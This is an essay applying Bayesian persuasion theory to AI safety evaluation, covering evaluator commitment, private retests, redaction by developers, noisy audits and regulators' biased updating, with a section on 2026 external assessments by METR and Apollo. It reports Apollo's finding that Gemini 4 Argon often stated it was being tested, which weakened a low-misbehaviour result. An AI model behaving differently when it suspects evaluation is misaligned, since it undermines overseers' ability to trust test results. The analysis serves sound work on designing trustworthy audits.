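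Suppose a developer knows that its model's true score is 0.6. If it stays silent, the regulator will treat the model as a 0.8 after a pass and as a 0.3 after a fail. With a fixed pass mark of 0.55, the developer is sure to pass, so it stays silent and gets 0.8. If the regulator lowers the probability of a pass to 0.6, silence gives the developer 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 on average. That is no better than disclosing the true score, and Lichtig and Mass assume that an indifferent sender discloses. More generally, if a₁ and a₂ are the regulator's actions after a fail and a pass, the highest probability of passing at which a developer with a score of x will disclose is

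(x − a₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

The regulator can set these probabilities without knowing the score by drawing the pass mark at random from a suitable range and keeping it hidden until the developer has decided whether to disclose. The random pass mark makes the test less accurate for developers that really have no evidence, so the regulator uses it only for middling scores, where it leads to enough extra disclosure to justify the lost accuracy.

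In the benchmark, randomising reports helped an evaluator that wanted approvals. In Lichtig and Mass's model, the party that wants accurate information chooses the test, and it accepts some error in the test to get better information from the developer. The model assumes that disclosed evidence settles the question completely, so partial or misleading internal results would require a different analysis.

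### Secret models in bank stress tests

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) gives a reason for the secrecy that the banks challenged in court. In its model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from it only if it would perform well enough. A bank with the risky asset passes the stress test if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark, and otherwise has to switch to the safe asset and pay a penalty.

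If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank takes the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if the bank knows the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider that it might fail. A bank that would gain 1 by passing and lose 3 by failing takes the risk only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of passing. Since better assets are more likely to get a high estimate, secrecy makes the bank use what it knows about the asset's quality to decide whether to take it.

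The disadvantage of secrecy is that a cautious bank may also avoid risky assets that would be good for society. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is still better than full transparency if the regulator can choose the pass mark, because the regulator can encourage those investments by making the test easier. Sometimes the regulator can do better still by telling the bank when the regulator's estimate is very high and saying nothing otherwise. The bank is then more careful when it hears nothing, but takes more risk when it learns that it will pass.

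Transparency can be better if one pass mark has to apply to banks that differ enough. A low mark that reassures a cautious bank may not deter a reckless one. The same could be true of AI developers, which range from companies with large safety teams to newcomers that release whatever they can. The argument for secrecy also depends on the regulator failing some banks whose investments it would by then prefer to approve, because the threat of failure keeps the other banks careful.

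### When noise shows developers where to cut corners

A regulator might add noise to published test results to protect the privacy of people in the data. One method, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's record can affect the published figures. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, examine what happens if a developer knows where the noise will be greatest.

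In their model, the auditor publishes noisy statistics on several kinds of harm. It has a fixed privacy budget, which it can divide to make some statistics more accurate than others, and limited capacity to follow up on what they show. The developer sees how the auditor has divided its privacy budget and follow-up capacity, then decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm. It weighs that effort against its exposure to the audit, so it works harder on the harms that the auditor can see more clearly.

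In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, three harms are equally large, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor divides its resources equally, the developer reduces every harm to 84 percent of its original size. If the auditor gives the first harm 80 percent of the privacy budget and 60 percent of the follow-up, the developer reduces that harm to 69 percent and leaves the others at 95 percent. Their measure of poorly observed harm, which weights each kind by how much society cares about it, falls by about 17 percent.

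Uneven accuracy can also make things worse. Burnat and Davidson prove this for two harms that differ only in how clearly the auditor sees them, when the developer spends its whole budget on reducing them and the less visible harm matters enough. The developer then shifts effort to the more visible harm, and the measure ends up higher than if the developer had split its effort equally.

The model requires the auditor, or a service the auditor trusts, to control the noise, because a developer that added its own noise could hide whatever it liked. Burnat and Davidson tested their method only on simulated developers. They present the model as advice for possible future audits and give no evidence that anyone already audits AI this way. In their model, the developer knows in advance which results will be noisy, whereas developers in Truong and colleagues' model can't predict the tasks and so have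 to prepare broadly.

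## Whether the evaluator can be held to its rule

Every report so far depends on the evaluator promising, before the tests, to follow an announced rule whatever the results, and on the regulator believing that it will. The evaluator then has to run the test it announced and report the result it got. It must not run further tests in private and report only the good results.

### The temptation after a bad result

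The benchmark's best rule passes 60 models out of 90, of which 54 are safe, so a model with a pass is safe with probability 0.9, exactly the regulator's threshold. The evaluator could have gained an approval for each of the 30 models it fails by writing "pass" instead. But if it did this for just one of them, a model with a pass would be safe with probability 54/61, or 0.885, and a regulator that knew this would refuse all 61.

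An evaluator that expects to break its rule sometimes can compensate by announcing a stricter one. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, mention work by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin on a sender who, with some probability, can freely change the message. Suppose the benchmark evaluator can do this for one model in six and always writes "pass" when it can. If it announces full disclosure, its cheating will produce exactly as many false passes as the best rule would have included, and it will still win approval for two thirds of models. If it can change the message any more often, a "pass" can never imply a probability as high as 0.9, and the approval rate drops to zero.

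### Law, reputation and visible tests

Kamenica and Gentzkow justify assuming commitment by citing laws that force disclosure, senders' concern for their reputations, and the advance registration of tests. They also note that no other form of communication can give the sender a higher payoff than commitment does, because the receiver's beliefs average to the prior however the sender communicates. The benchmark evaluator therefore cannot lie, hint or withhold its way to approval for more than two thirds of models. Weaker commitment never helps the evaluator, but it can help or hurt the regulator, as the earlier comparison with cheap talk and voluntary disclosure showed.

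Reputation keeps an evaluator honest only if it expects to write enough future reports. Suppose the regulator permanently stops believing the benchmark evaluator once it catches a false pass. The evaluator gains one approval by cheating but risks losing an average of two thirds of an approval on every later model. If the regulator always catches false passes, two future reports are enough to keep the evaluator honest. If the regulator catches one in twenty, the evaluator must expect to write at least thirty. The evaluator must expect ten times as many reports if the punishment is only compulsory full disclosure, because it would still win approval for 60 percent of models.

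The evaluator needs less of a reputation when the regulator can see which tests it runs. As Arieli and Stewart recall, Kamenica and Gentzkow show in an extension that the sender gets its full commitment payoff if the receiver can see which test the sender chose and can verify the results. Suppose the regulator knows that the evaluator is running the five-task test, and the evaluator can hide the score sheet but not forge it. Hiding a fail gains nothing, because the regulator knows that the evaluator would have shown a pass. The regulator can therefore rely on the visible choice of test instead of a promise. This argument assumes that the regulator knows about every test.

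### Private retests

The drug industry shows what can go wrong when an evaluator doesn't keep to its reporting rule. Companies register some trials with the US regulator, the FDA, but can run others after a drug is on the market. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a study of 4,209 trials whose results were due to the FDA in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41 percent of them were reported within the one-year deadline. They also note that Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

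In their model, the evaluator first runs one test in public. It then learns how many more tests it can run in private, a number the regulator doesn't know. It chooses these tests one at a time and shows whichever results it likes. It can't forge a result, and it cares only about the regulator's decision.

The evaluator's ability to test privately does no harm if the regulator knows how many tests it can run. If everyone knows that the evaluator can run exactly three more tests, for example, it could run three uninformative ones and show all the results, which would prove that it was hiding nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that the evaluator then gets the full commitment payoff in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

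If the regulator is unsure of the number, the evaluator's payoff depends on whether it would ever want to prove more than its best report does. Dai and colleagues call a belief "credible" if the sender could not do better by revealing the true state, in any state the belief leaves open. Both beliefs in the benchmark's best report are credible, because at 0.9 the evaluator already has approval and at 0 it has no good news to reveal.

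Their main theorem covers cases where the sender always prefers a higher decision and higher states make higher decisions more attractive to the receiver. The sender can then reach its commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the sender's capacity, if and only if the sender's best report produces only credible beliefs. Dai and colleagues name the prosecutor as an example. A plain pass/fail report can therefore survive private retests.

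A regulator with a middle option changes this. In the earlier example, the regulator restricted a model at a belief of 0.5 that it was safe and released it fully at 0.9, and a restricted release was worth 0.7 to the evaluator. Of 80 models, 60 got the lower message, and half of those were safe. If the evaluator could test those 60 again, it would, and it would show every result that proved a model safe, because a full release is worth 1. Suppose it can retest 30 of them and proves 15 safe. Only 15 of the remaining 45 are then safe, so the regulator's belief about them falls to a third. The regulator blocks all 45, and the original report no longer gets them a restricted release.

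An evaluator that has to guess the threshold has a similar incentive to break its rule. Under its best report on the S-shaped curve, a pass left the regulator's belief at 0.75 and earned the evaluator 0.844, whereas proof of safety would have earned it 1.

Dai and colleagues give a formula for the loss when the evaluator can run at most one private test and the prior is below the lower threshold. For the same regulator with a prior of 0.3, the evaluator would earn 0.42 with full commitment and 0.30 from full disclosure. If it has an even chance of being able to run the private test, it can earn at most 0.377. The worst case is a 72 percent chance, where it can earn at most 0.357 and loses about half of the gain from commitment. With other numbers, it can lose nearly all of the gain.

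The proof compares evaluators with different capacities, meaning the number of private tests they can run. An evaluator that can run four tests can copy one that can run three, then use the fourth to reveal the state and show the result only if it helps. If the best report were still possible in equilibrium, each extra test would therefore raise the payoff by at least some fixed amount. Payoffs are bounded, so this can hold for only a limited number of capacities. Once the regulator thinks that enough different capacities are reasonably likely, no equilibrium gives the evaluator its commitment payoff. If the regulator is nearly sure of one capacity, some equilibrium still comes close to that payoff.

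Even the favourable result for pass/fail reports applies only to the evaluator's best equilibrium. If the regulator can't rule out any number of private tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the evaluator uses the public test to reveal everything a test can show. The regulator then interprets any later, incomplete evidence as unfavourably as that evidence allows. In the benchmark, this would cut the approval rate from two thirds to 60 percent. Dai and colleagues leave open which equilibrium to expect.

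### Why a Toronto paper reaches the opposite result

In Arieli and Stewart's paper, published by the University of Toronto, all tests are private. The evaluator chooses them all at once and shows whichever results it likes, while the regulator knows only the probability of each number of tests. Arieli and Stewart prove that some equilibrium still gives the evaluator its full commitment payoff if two conditions hold. The evaluator must always be able to run at least one test, and the regulator must have a "punishing action", one that the evaluator never prefers to the decisions its best report would bring. Such an action always exists when the evaluator cares only about the decision, and when the evaluator wants approvals, the action is refusal.

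The evaluator in their construction runs the same test as often as it can and shows the regulator one good result if it gets any. The regulator allows for the hidden attempts, so the test has to be harder than the benchmark's. Suppose the evaluator always gets one attempt, and after each attempt has an even chance of getting another. If safe models always pass and an unsafe model has a one in eleven chance of passing each attempt, then an unsafe model has a one in six chance of passing at least once. A reported pass then means the model is safe with probability exactly 0.9, compared with 0.943 if the evaluator had run the test only once. The regulator approves two thirds of models, as before.

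Dai and colleagues trace the difference between the two papers to what the regulator may believe when it sees something it did not expect. Arieli and Stewart use a weaker kind of equilibrium, which places no limits on such beliefs. If the evaluator unexpectedly produced proof that a model was safe, the regulator could ignore the proof and block the model, so the evaluator would gain nothing by looking for it. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to rule out any state that the evidence rules out. The lack of a public test does not explain the difference, since they say that most of their results also hold without one, as long as the evaluator can run at least one private test.

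Their assumption seems closer to a real release decision, since an official would find it hard to defend ignoring conclusive evidence of safety. The disagreement hardly matters when there are only two possible decisions, because the benchmark's pass/fail report is still possible under either assumption.

Arieli and Stewart's result has a different weakness. In the benchmark, silence has to mean that the model is certainly unsafe. If there is any chance that the evaluator couldn't run a test, silence no longer proves this, and no equilibrium gives the evaluator its commitment payoff. Britain's institute had such a reason for silence when it lost access to new models for 17 days. The report with a middle option is more robust because its worse message leaves the regulator with a 0.5 probability that the model is safe. In that example, Arieli and Stewart's condition allows the evaluator to be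 unable to test up to 62.5 percent of the time.

### When readers can check for themselves

A regulator that doubts a report might run its own test. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models a sender addressing a large audience whose members each decide whether to pay to learn the truth. The sender may be vague, but any claim that the audience can verify must be true. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that cheaper checking can lead the sender to issue less informative public signals, because bold claims prompt more checking.

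Lukyanov and Safaryan's own formulas support this conclusion only weakly. A reader whose belief is μ gains μ(1 − μ) by checking. This gain is greatest at 0.5 and zero at certainty, so vague messages attract more checking than bold ones. The sender's payoff is also highest when readers are certain, so a sender free to commit to any report would reveal everything, however much checking cost. The conclusion therefore has to come from the truthfulness requirement. When the sender can only show hard evidence or stay silent, Lukyanov and Safaryan find that the effect could go either way. They get the headline result by adding labels that nobody can verify, and they only sketch the proof.

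They also point out that models with a single reader can give the opposite answer, citing work by Matysková and Montes in which the sender reveals more to deter the reader from investigating. The benchmark behaves this way. Let the regulator pay c for a perfect test of its own, measured in units of its gain from a safe release. After a pass that leaves it with a belief of μ, approval without a check exposes it to an expected loss of 9(1 − μ). It therefore skips the check only if

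μ ≥ 1 − c/9

When c is 0.9 or more, the regulator accepts the usual pass, which means a 0.9 probability that the model is safe, without running its own test. If c falls to 0.45, a pass has to mean a probability of 0.95, and the evaluator's best choice is to meet that standard. It then passes 8 percent of unsafe models instead of 17 percent and wins approval for 63 percent of all models. The regulator still never runs its test, but its gain per model rises from zero to 0.32 because the threat of testing is enough to make the evaluator more careful. An AI regulator resembles this single reader more than a mass audience, although the public also reads evaluators' reports.

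### What evaluators agreed to in autumn 2026

The theory gives the evaluator control over its own report. Evaluators that work inside AI companies share that control with the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get employee-like access. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. The company explained that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and that evaluators with deep access could share evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

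METR had worked under stricter terms until then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They published the review five days after the announcement but had started it under the old terms. They worked only from the company's internal risk report.

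The November assessment was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of the company's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

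METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which sounds broader than "narrow". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

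So the company redacted nothing while it held a veto, but a great deal after giving it up. The most likely reason is the depth of the evaluator's access. An evaluator that sees more secrets writes a report with more to remove, so better access can improve the evaluator's knowledge much more than the reader's. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

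METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording does not distinguish 1.97 from 1.1. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

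OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire let each publish independently within an agreed scope, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### Fixing the claim in advance

On 30 September, Apollo Research proposed claim-by-claim public reports, which offer another approach to commitment. If the developer has to state a claim before the evaluator tests it, neither can wait for the results and then choose the question that the results answer best. OpenAI similarly considers reports most useful when they specify the claim the test was meant to examine.

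A verdict on a claim can include more than pass or fail. In October, Apollo Research assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and found a much lower rate of misbehaviour than in earlier models. But the model's outputs also more often included statements that it was being tested, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the finding. A report that said only "claim confirmed" would have left out this reason for doubt.

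Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the emphasis on verifying claims is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' present claims are too vague to confirm or refute and leave out important risks, and that evaluators should instead investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. One of her reasons bears directly on commitment. If an evaluator gives only an overall judgement, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, whereas published evidence lets them judge the evaluator too.

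The two proposals guard against different failures. Fixing the claim in advance limits the evaluator's choice of what to report on, but it doesn't prevent private retests or a dishonest verdict. Publishing the evidence makes the verdict easier to check, though readers still can't see any tests the evaluator left out. Both proposals depend on how much the developer lets the evaluator publish.

### Redaction as a second blur

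Suppose an honest evaluator writes down everything it finds, but a developer seeking approval can redact the report before the regulator sees it. With the benchmark's numbers, the developer still can't win approval for more than two thirds of its models. It could reach that limit if it could commit to redacting the verdict on every safe model and on one unsafe model in six. A redacted verdict would then mean a 0.9 probability that the model was safe. The regulator may therefore learn no more from an honest evaluator than from a biased one.

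In practice, the developer reads the report before deciding what to remove. If its only motive were to hide bad news, the regulator would assume the worst from a visible redaction, as it would from the silence of someone known to have evidence. But developers also redact to protect real secrets. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and secrets are equally common in reports on safe and unsafe models. The developer redacts the verdict if the report contains a secret or the verdict is bad.

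| Share of reports with a real secret | Probability that the model is safe, after a visible redaction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.60 |

In every row but the last, a redaction lowers the probability that the model is safe. A regulator with a threshold of 0.9 refuses all the redacted models, including safe ones whose developers had a good reason for secrecy. Those developers would benefit from a way to report the verdict without revealing the secret. A regulator with a threshold of 0.4 approves redacted models once at least 44 percent of reports contain real secrets, and it then approves every unsafe model.

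The regulator can draw these inferences only if it can see that something was redacted. If the report listed problems and the developer could delete them without trace, every report would appear to show no problems and the regulator's belief would stay at 0.6. METR's right to say that Anthropic had removed something, and to say whether it mattered, prevents this.

The November redactions left the verdict in place but removed much of the support for it. A regulator that trusts METR still learned that progress had probably doubled in speed, but one that doesn't can't check this and has to rely on METR's reputation. That is a lot to ask here, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

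The redactions may themselves be informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even if that was its only motive, a company has more such information to protect when its research is accelerating. Suppose a company would redact this heavily 80 percent of the time when acceleration is fast and 20 percent of the time when it is slow. A reader who started at even odds should then put the probability of fast acceleration at 80 percent after seeing the redactions. METR's explicit estimate makes most of this inference unnecessary, but readers of a report without such an estimate would need it.

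A redaction reveals nothing about the results if the developer always removes the same category of information, such as the amount of computing power used, whatever the results are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a more flexible scheme for tests of biological risk in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, with one tier of information for the public, one for trusted networks and one for private disclosure. The tier for some items can depend on the results, so a public reader who knows the scheme can suspect that a missing result was alarming. A regulator with access to the private tier loses no information, and there are good reasons not to publish a recipe for a weapon.

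Delays can have the same effect as redactions. If a regulator has to decide on Friday and the developer delays the report until Monday, the regulator has no more to read than if every page had been blacked out. If developers ask for delays more often when the findings are bad, a regulator that has received nothing by Friday should be less confident that the model is safe.

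## Regulators who do not update as the model assumes

Even if the evaluator keeps its promise and the developer redacts nothing, the report may not persuade the regulator. In the theory, the regulator updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that the evaluator knows, and approves as soon as its belief reaches the threshold. Few people update that exactly, and under the benchmark's best rule even a small error can change the decision.

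### A threshold of 0.91

The benchmark evaluator passes every safe model and one unsafe model in six, so a model that passes is safe with probability exactly 0.9. If the regulator's true threshold is 0.91, the regulator refuses every model, and the evaluator's payoff falls from two thirds to zero. If the evaluator had aimed for 0.91, it would have passed 15 percent of unsafe models instead of 17 percent, and the regulator would have approved 65.9 percent of all models, less than one percentage point below the maximum.

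Even a slight doubt therefore justifies a safety margin. If the threshold is either 0.9 or 0.91, the evaluator should aim for 0.91 once the chance of the higher figure exceeds 1.1 percent. Full disclosure gives the largest possible margin and wins approval for 60 percent of models. It does better than the one-in-six rule if there is more than a one in ten chance that the regulator would reject a belief of 0.9. Full disclosure would halve the number of convictions for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, because his judge has a much lower threshold.

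*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that typical persuasion problems are robust to very slight ignorance about what the receiver wants, although some are fragile. The benchmark seems to be robust. Its exact rule can fail completely, but the less uncertain the evaluator is, the smaller the safety margin it needs and the less it loses by adding one.

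### Persuasion in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people choose and read such reports. In the 2019 working-paper version, 384 New York University students played 25 paid rounds as senders or receivers. In each round, a ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The prior probability of red was therefore 1/3, and the threshold for guessing red was 1/2. The sender's best rule is to say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue balls.

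Senders announced a rule for choosing their message, learned the ball's colour and could then secretly revise the rule. The announced rule determined the message with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent. Some senders could say anything, while others could withhold the colour but not misstate it. The table shows how informative the rules were, measured by the correlation between the colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make.

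| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved both groups in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. With full commitment, the ability to lie should have made no difference, yet senders who could lie revealed much less. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders choose a rule as if they were not bound by it. When senders could lie and the announced rule applied 80 percent of the time, 46 percent of strategies resembled the theoretical one. In another 30 percent, the sender reported "red" whatever the colour, which told the receiver nothing. Commitment-blind senders who could withhold the colour but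 not lie about it always revealed it.

Receivers didn't switch from blue to red at a belief of one half. The supplement to the 2022 paper describes a simpler version of the experiment with 70 students and two messages. Receivers guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the correct posterior was above one half, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. With a posterior above one half, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 percent if it was "blue". A regulator might similarly give the word "pass" more weight than its error rates justify.

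Most receivers were still consistent. For 89 percent of them, a personal threshold explained more than four fifths of their guesses, but only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. The others were too sceptical or too gullible. A sender who doesn't know the receiver's threshold therefore faces a smooth curve instead of a step. An evaluator that has to guess the regulator's threshold is in the same position.

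Given how receivers behaved in the main experiment, the sender's best rule had an informativeness of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Under this rule, the sender says "red" for 37 percent of blue balls, so a ball reported as "red" is red with probability 0.57, which includes a safety margin of seven percentage points.

A further 72 students played a version in which a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents, which raised the threshold to 3/4. Under the best rule, the sender then reports "red" for one blue ball in six, the same fraction as in the benchmark. Senders revealed more, but the increase was only about a third of what the theory predicts. A significant minority chose rules that would have persuaded a Bayesian with a threshold of 1/2 but not 3/4. An evaluator that made the same mistake with a strict regulator would win no approvals.

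Two other experiments fit the theory better. In Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (2017), the sender put two red cards and three blue ones into red or blue envelopes. The receiver saw how the sender had sorted them, then guessed the colour of the card in a randomly chosen envelope. If the sender put two red and two blue cards in red envelopes, a receiver shown a red envelope would face even odds. Nguyen calculated that, to get the most red guesses, senders should put only one blue card in a red envelope unless receivers at even odds would guess red at least three times in four. In the main sessions, which had 84 students and 80 paid rounds, receivers behaved as predicted in 91 percent of rounds, and about 70 percent of senders were choosing the best strategy by the end. Evaluators of frontier models are unlikely to get 80 rounds of practice, and senders seemed to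 choose at random in pilot sessions with more strategies and only 16 paid rounds.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) gave 92 students in Arizona a similar task with a prior of 0.3. Senders could choose a perfect detector, no detector or a blurred one that reported "red" for every red ball and a fifth of the blue ones. Senders chose the blurred detector 66 percent of the time, and receivers followed its "red" signal 86 percent of the time. Receivers probably followed the signal more often than in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment because it raised the probability of a red ball to 0.68, well above one half.

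All these experiments paid students small sums, whereas a regulator has expert staff and more time. But experts may still update incorrectly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (De Clippel and Zhang, 2020) cites several studies that found judges making statistical errors, including neglect of base rates. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes evidence from outside the laboratory as "quite sparse" and proposes a way to test for persuasion in field data without knowing what the sender wants.

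### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

Economists often describe noisy decisions with a model called quantal response, in which people usually choose the better option but err more often when the options are close in value. The benchmark regulator gains 10μ − 9 by approving instead of refusing, so under quantal response it approves with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(10μ − 9)))

A higher β means fewer mistakes. At a belief of exactly 0.9, the regulator gains nothing either way and approves half the time, whatever the value of β. The one-in-six rule therefore loses half its approvals even if the regulator is almost perfectly rational. This illustration shows what the evaluator should do instead:

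| β | Chance of refusing a model known to be safe | What "pass" means under the best rule | Unsafe models passed | Approval rate | Regulator's gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 100% safe | 0% | 44% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97.7% safe | 3.5% | 60% | 0.47 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 92.6% safe | 12.0% | 64% | 0.17 |
| No mistakes | 0 | 90% safe | 16.7% | 67% | 0 |

A regulator that makes some mistakes does better than one that makes none, because the evaluator has to make "pass" more convincing. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* proves more generally that if the evaluator cares only about the decision, its best report, which is still upper censorship, reveals less to a more rational regulator.

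The same paper proves that an evaluator who doesn't know β can always earn at least half of what it could get by knowing β if it uses the upper-censorship report designed for a perfectly rational regulator. In the row for β = 5, the one-in-six rule has a 33 percent approval rate, compared with 60 percent for the best rule. With many possible scores, a plain pass/fail report has no such guarantee, because it removes the chance that the regulator will mistakenly approve some models just below the cutoff. If the evaluator's payoff depends on the truth as well as the decision, for instance because it is liable for harm, no single report can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff at every level of rationality.

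Quantal response fits the laboratory evidence fairly well. When Fréchette and colleagues combined it with the types of sender they had observed, the model reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the unexplained gap between senders who could lie and those who couldn't.

### Biased updating

Other mistakes have a consistent direction. De Clippel and Zhang study receivers whose belief is a fixed distortion, D(μ), of the correct posterior μ. Concavification still works if the evaluator plots its payoff from the distorted belief, v(D(μ)), against μ.

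Suppose the benchmark regulator is too conservative and moves only four fifths of the way from its prior of 0.6 to the correct posterior. To bring its belief to 0.9, a pass has to imply a 0.975 probability that the model is safe. The evaluator therefore passes only 4 percent of unsafe models, and the regulator's gain per model rises from zero to 0.46. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar benefit for a customer whose updating is biased against a product. If the regulator moved less than three quarters of the way, even proof of safety would leave its belief below 0.9, so it would refuse every model and gain nothing.

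Neglecting the base rate can do much more harm. A judge who ignored the prior of 0.3 and started by treating guilt and innocence as equally likely would convict on evidence that favoured neither side, so the prosecutor could win every case with an investigation that revealed nothing. The benchmark regulator, whose prior is above one half, would become stricter by making the same mistake, and the evaluator could pass only one unsafe model in nine. De Clippel and Zhang prove that Bayesian updating is neither always better nor always worse for the sender than any of the invertible distortions they study.

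A biased regulator may also respond to the order and repetition of evidence. Although a Bayesian learns nothing from a second proof of safety, a regulator that always moves halfway to the correct posterior would raise its belief that the system is safe from 0.6 to 0.8 after the first proof and to 0.9 after the second, so the evaluator could win approval by repeating the proof. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that experiments have found effects of gradual release and repetition. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows how to find the value of a two-step report by concavification when both sides know that they update differently.

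### When evaluator and regulator disagree from the start

The two sides may also update correctly from different priors. Suppose the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 to a model being safe and the regulator assigns 0.6. In the benchmark, this difference doesn't change the report, because only the regulator's prior determines how many unsafe models can pass. Under the same rule, the evaluator expects 83 percent of models to be approved and the regulator expects 67 percent.

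If the evaluator doesn't know the regulator's prior, it can plan for the least favourable one, as Rosenthal advises the prosecutor to do. Kosterina studies this problem, using the example of a drug company that designs a trial for the FDA. If the benchmark regulator's prior could be as low as 0.55, the evaluator would pass 14 percent of unsafe models instead of 17 percent.

Disagreement matters more when the regulator opens the model to a share of users equal to its belief. If the evaluator and regulator share a prior, every way of reporting gives the evaluator the same average share of users. But if the evaluator's prior is 0.8 and the regulator's is 0.6, the evaluator expects full disclosure to raise the average share from 0.6 to 0.8. Kartik, Lee and Suen find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that, roughly, each side expects more information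 to move the other towards its own prior. An evaluator that is more optimistic than the regulator therefore wants to reveal more, while one that is more pessimistic might seem better off staying silent.

With three or more states, even the pessimist can usually gain from a report. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives the three values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. The politician openly disagrees. Her probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1.

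She expects full disclosure to reduce his average effort to 1.1. But she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1, and his effort rises to 1.83. She puts the chance of this increase at nine in ten and so expects an average effort of 1.8, while he puts it at six in ten and expects the average to stay at 1.7.

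Alonso and Câmara prove that such a report exists for almost every pair of priors if the receiver's action equals the expected state and the sender's payoff always rises or always falls smoothly with that action. The result also covers a sender whose interests are exactly opposed to the receiver's, who would do best by revealing nothing if the two shared a prior.

### Evidence from somewhere else

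A regulator may also learn about models from a newspaper, a whistleblower or a second test. In the benchmark, even good news from another source can lead the regulator to refuse models that the evaluator passed. Of the 60 models that pass, 54 are safe, so each is safe with probability 0.9. If somebody else proves that one of those 54 is safe, the regulator approves it, but the probability for each of the other 59 falls to 53/59, or 0.898, and the regulator refuses them all.

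*Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) studies a sender who fears this kind of interference. The sender first finds the reports with the highest guaranteed payoff, assuming an opponent can see each message and add whatever information would hurt the sender most. Among those, the sender picks the one that would give the highest payoff if there were no opponent.

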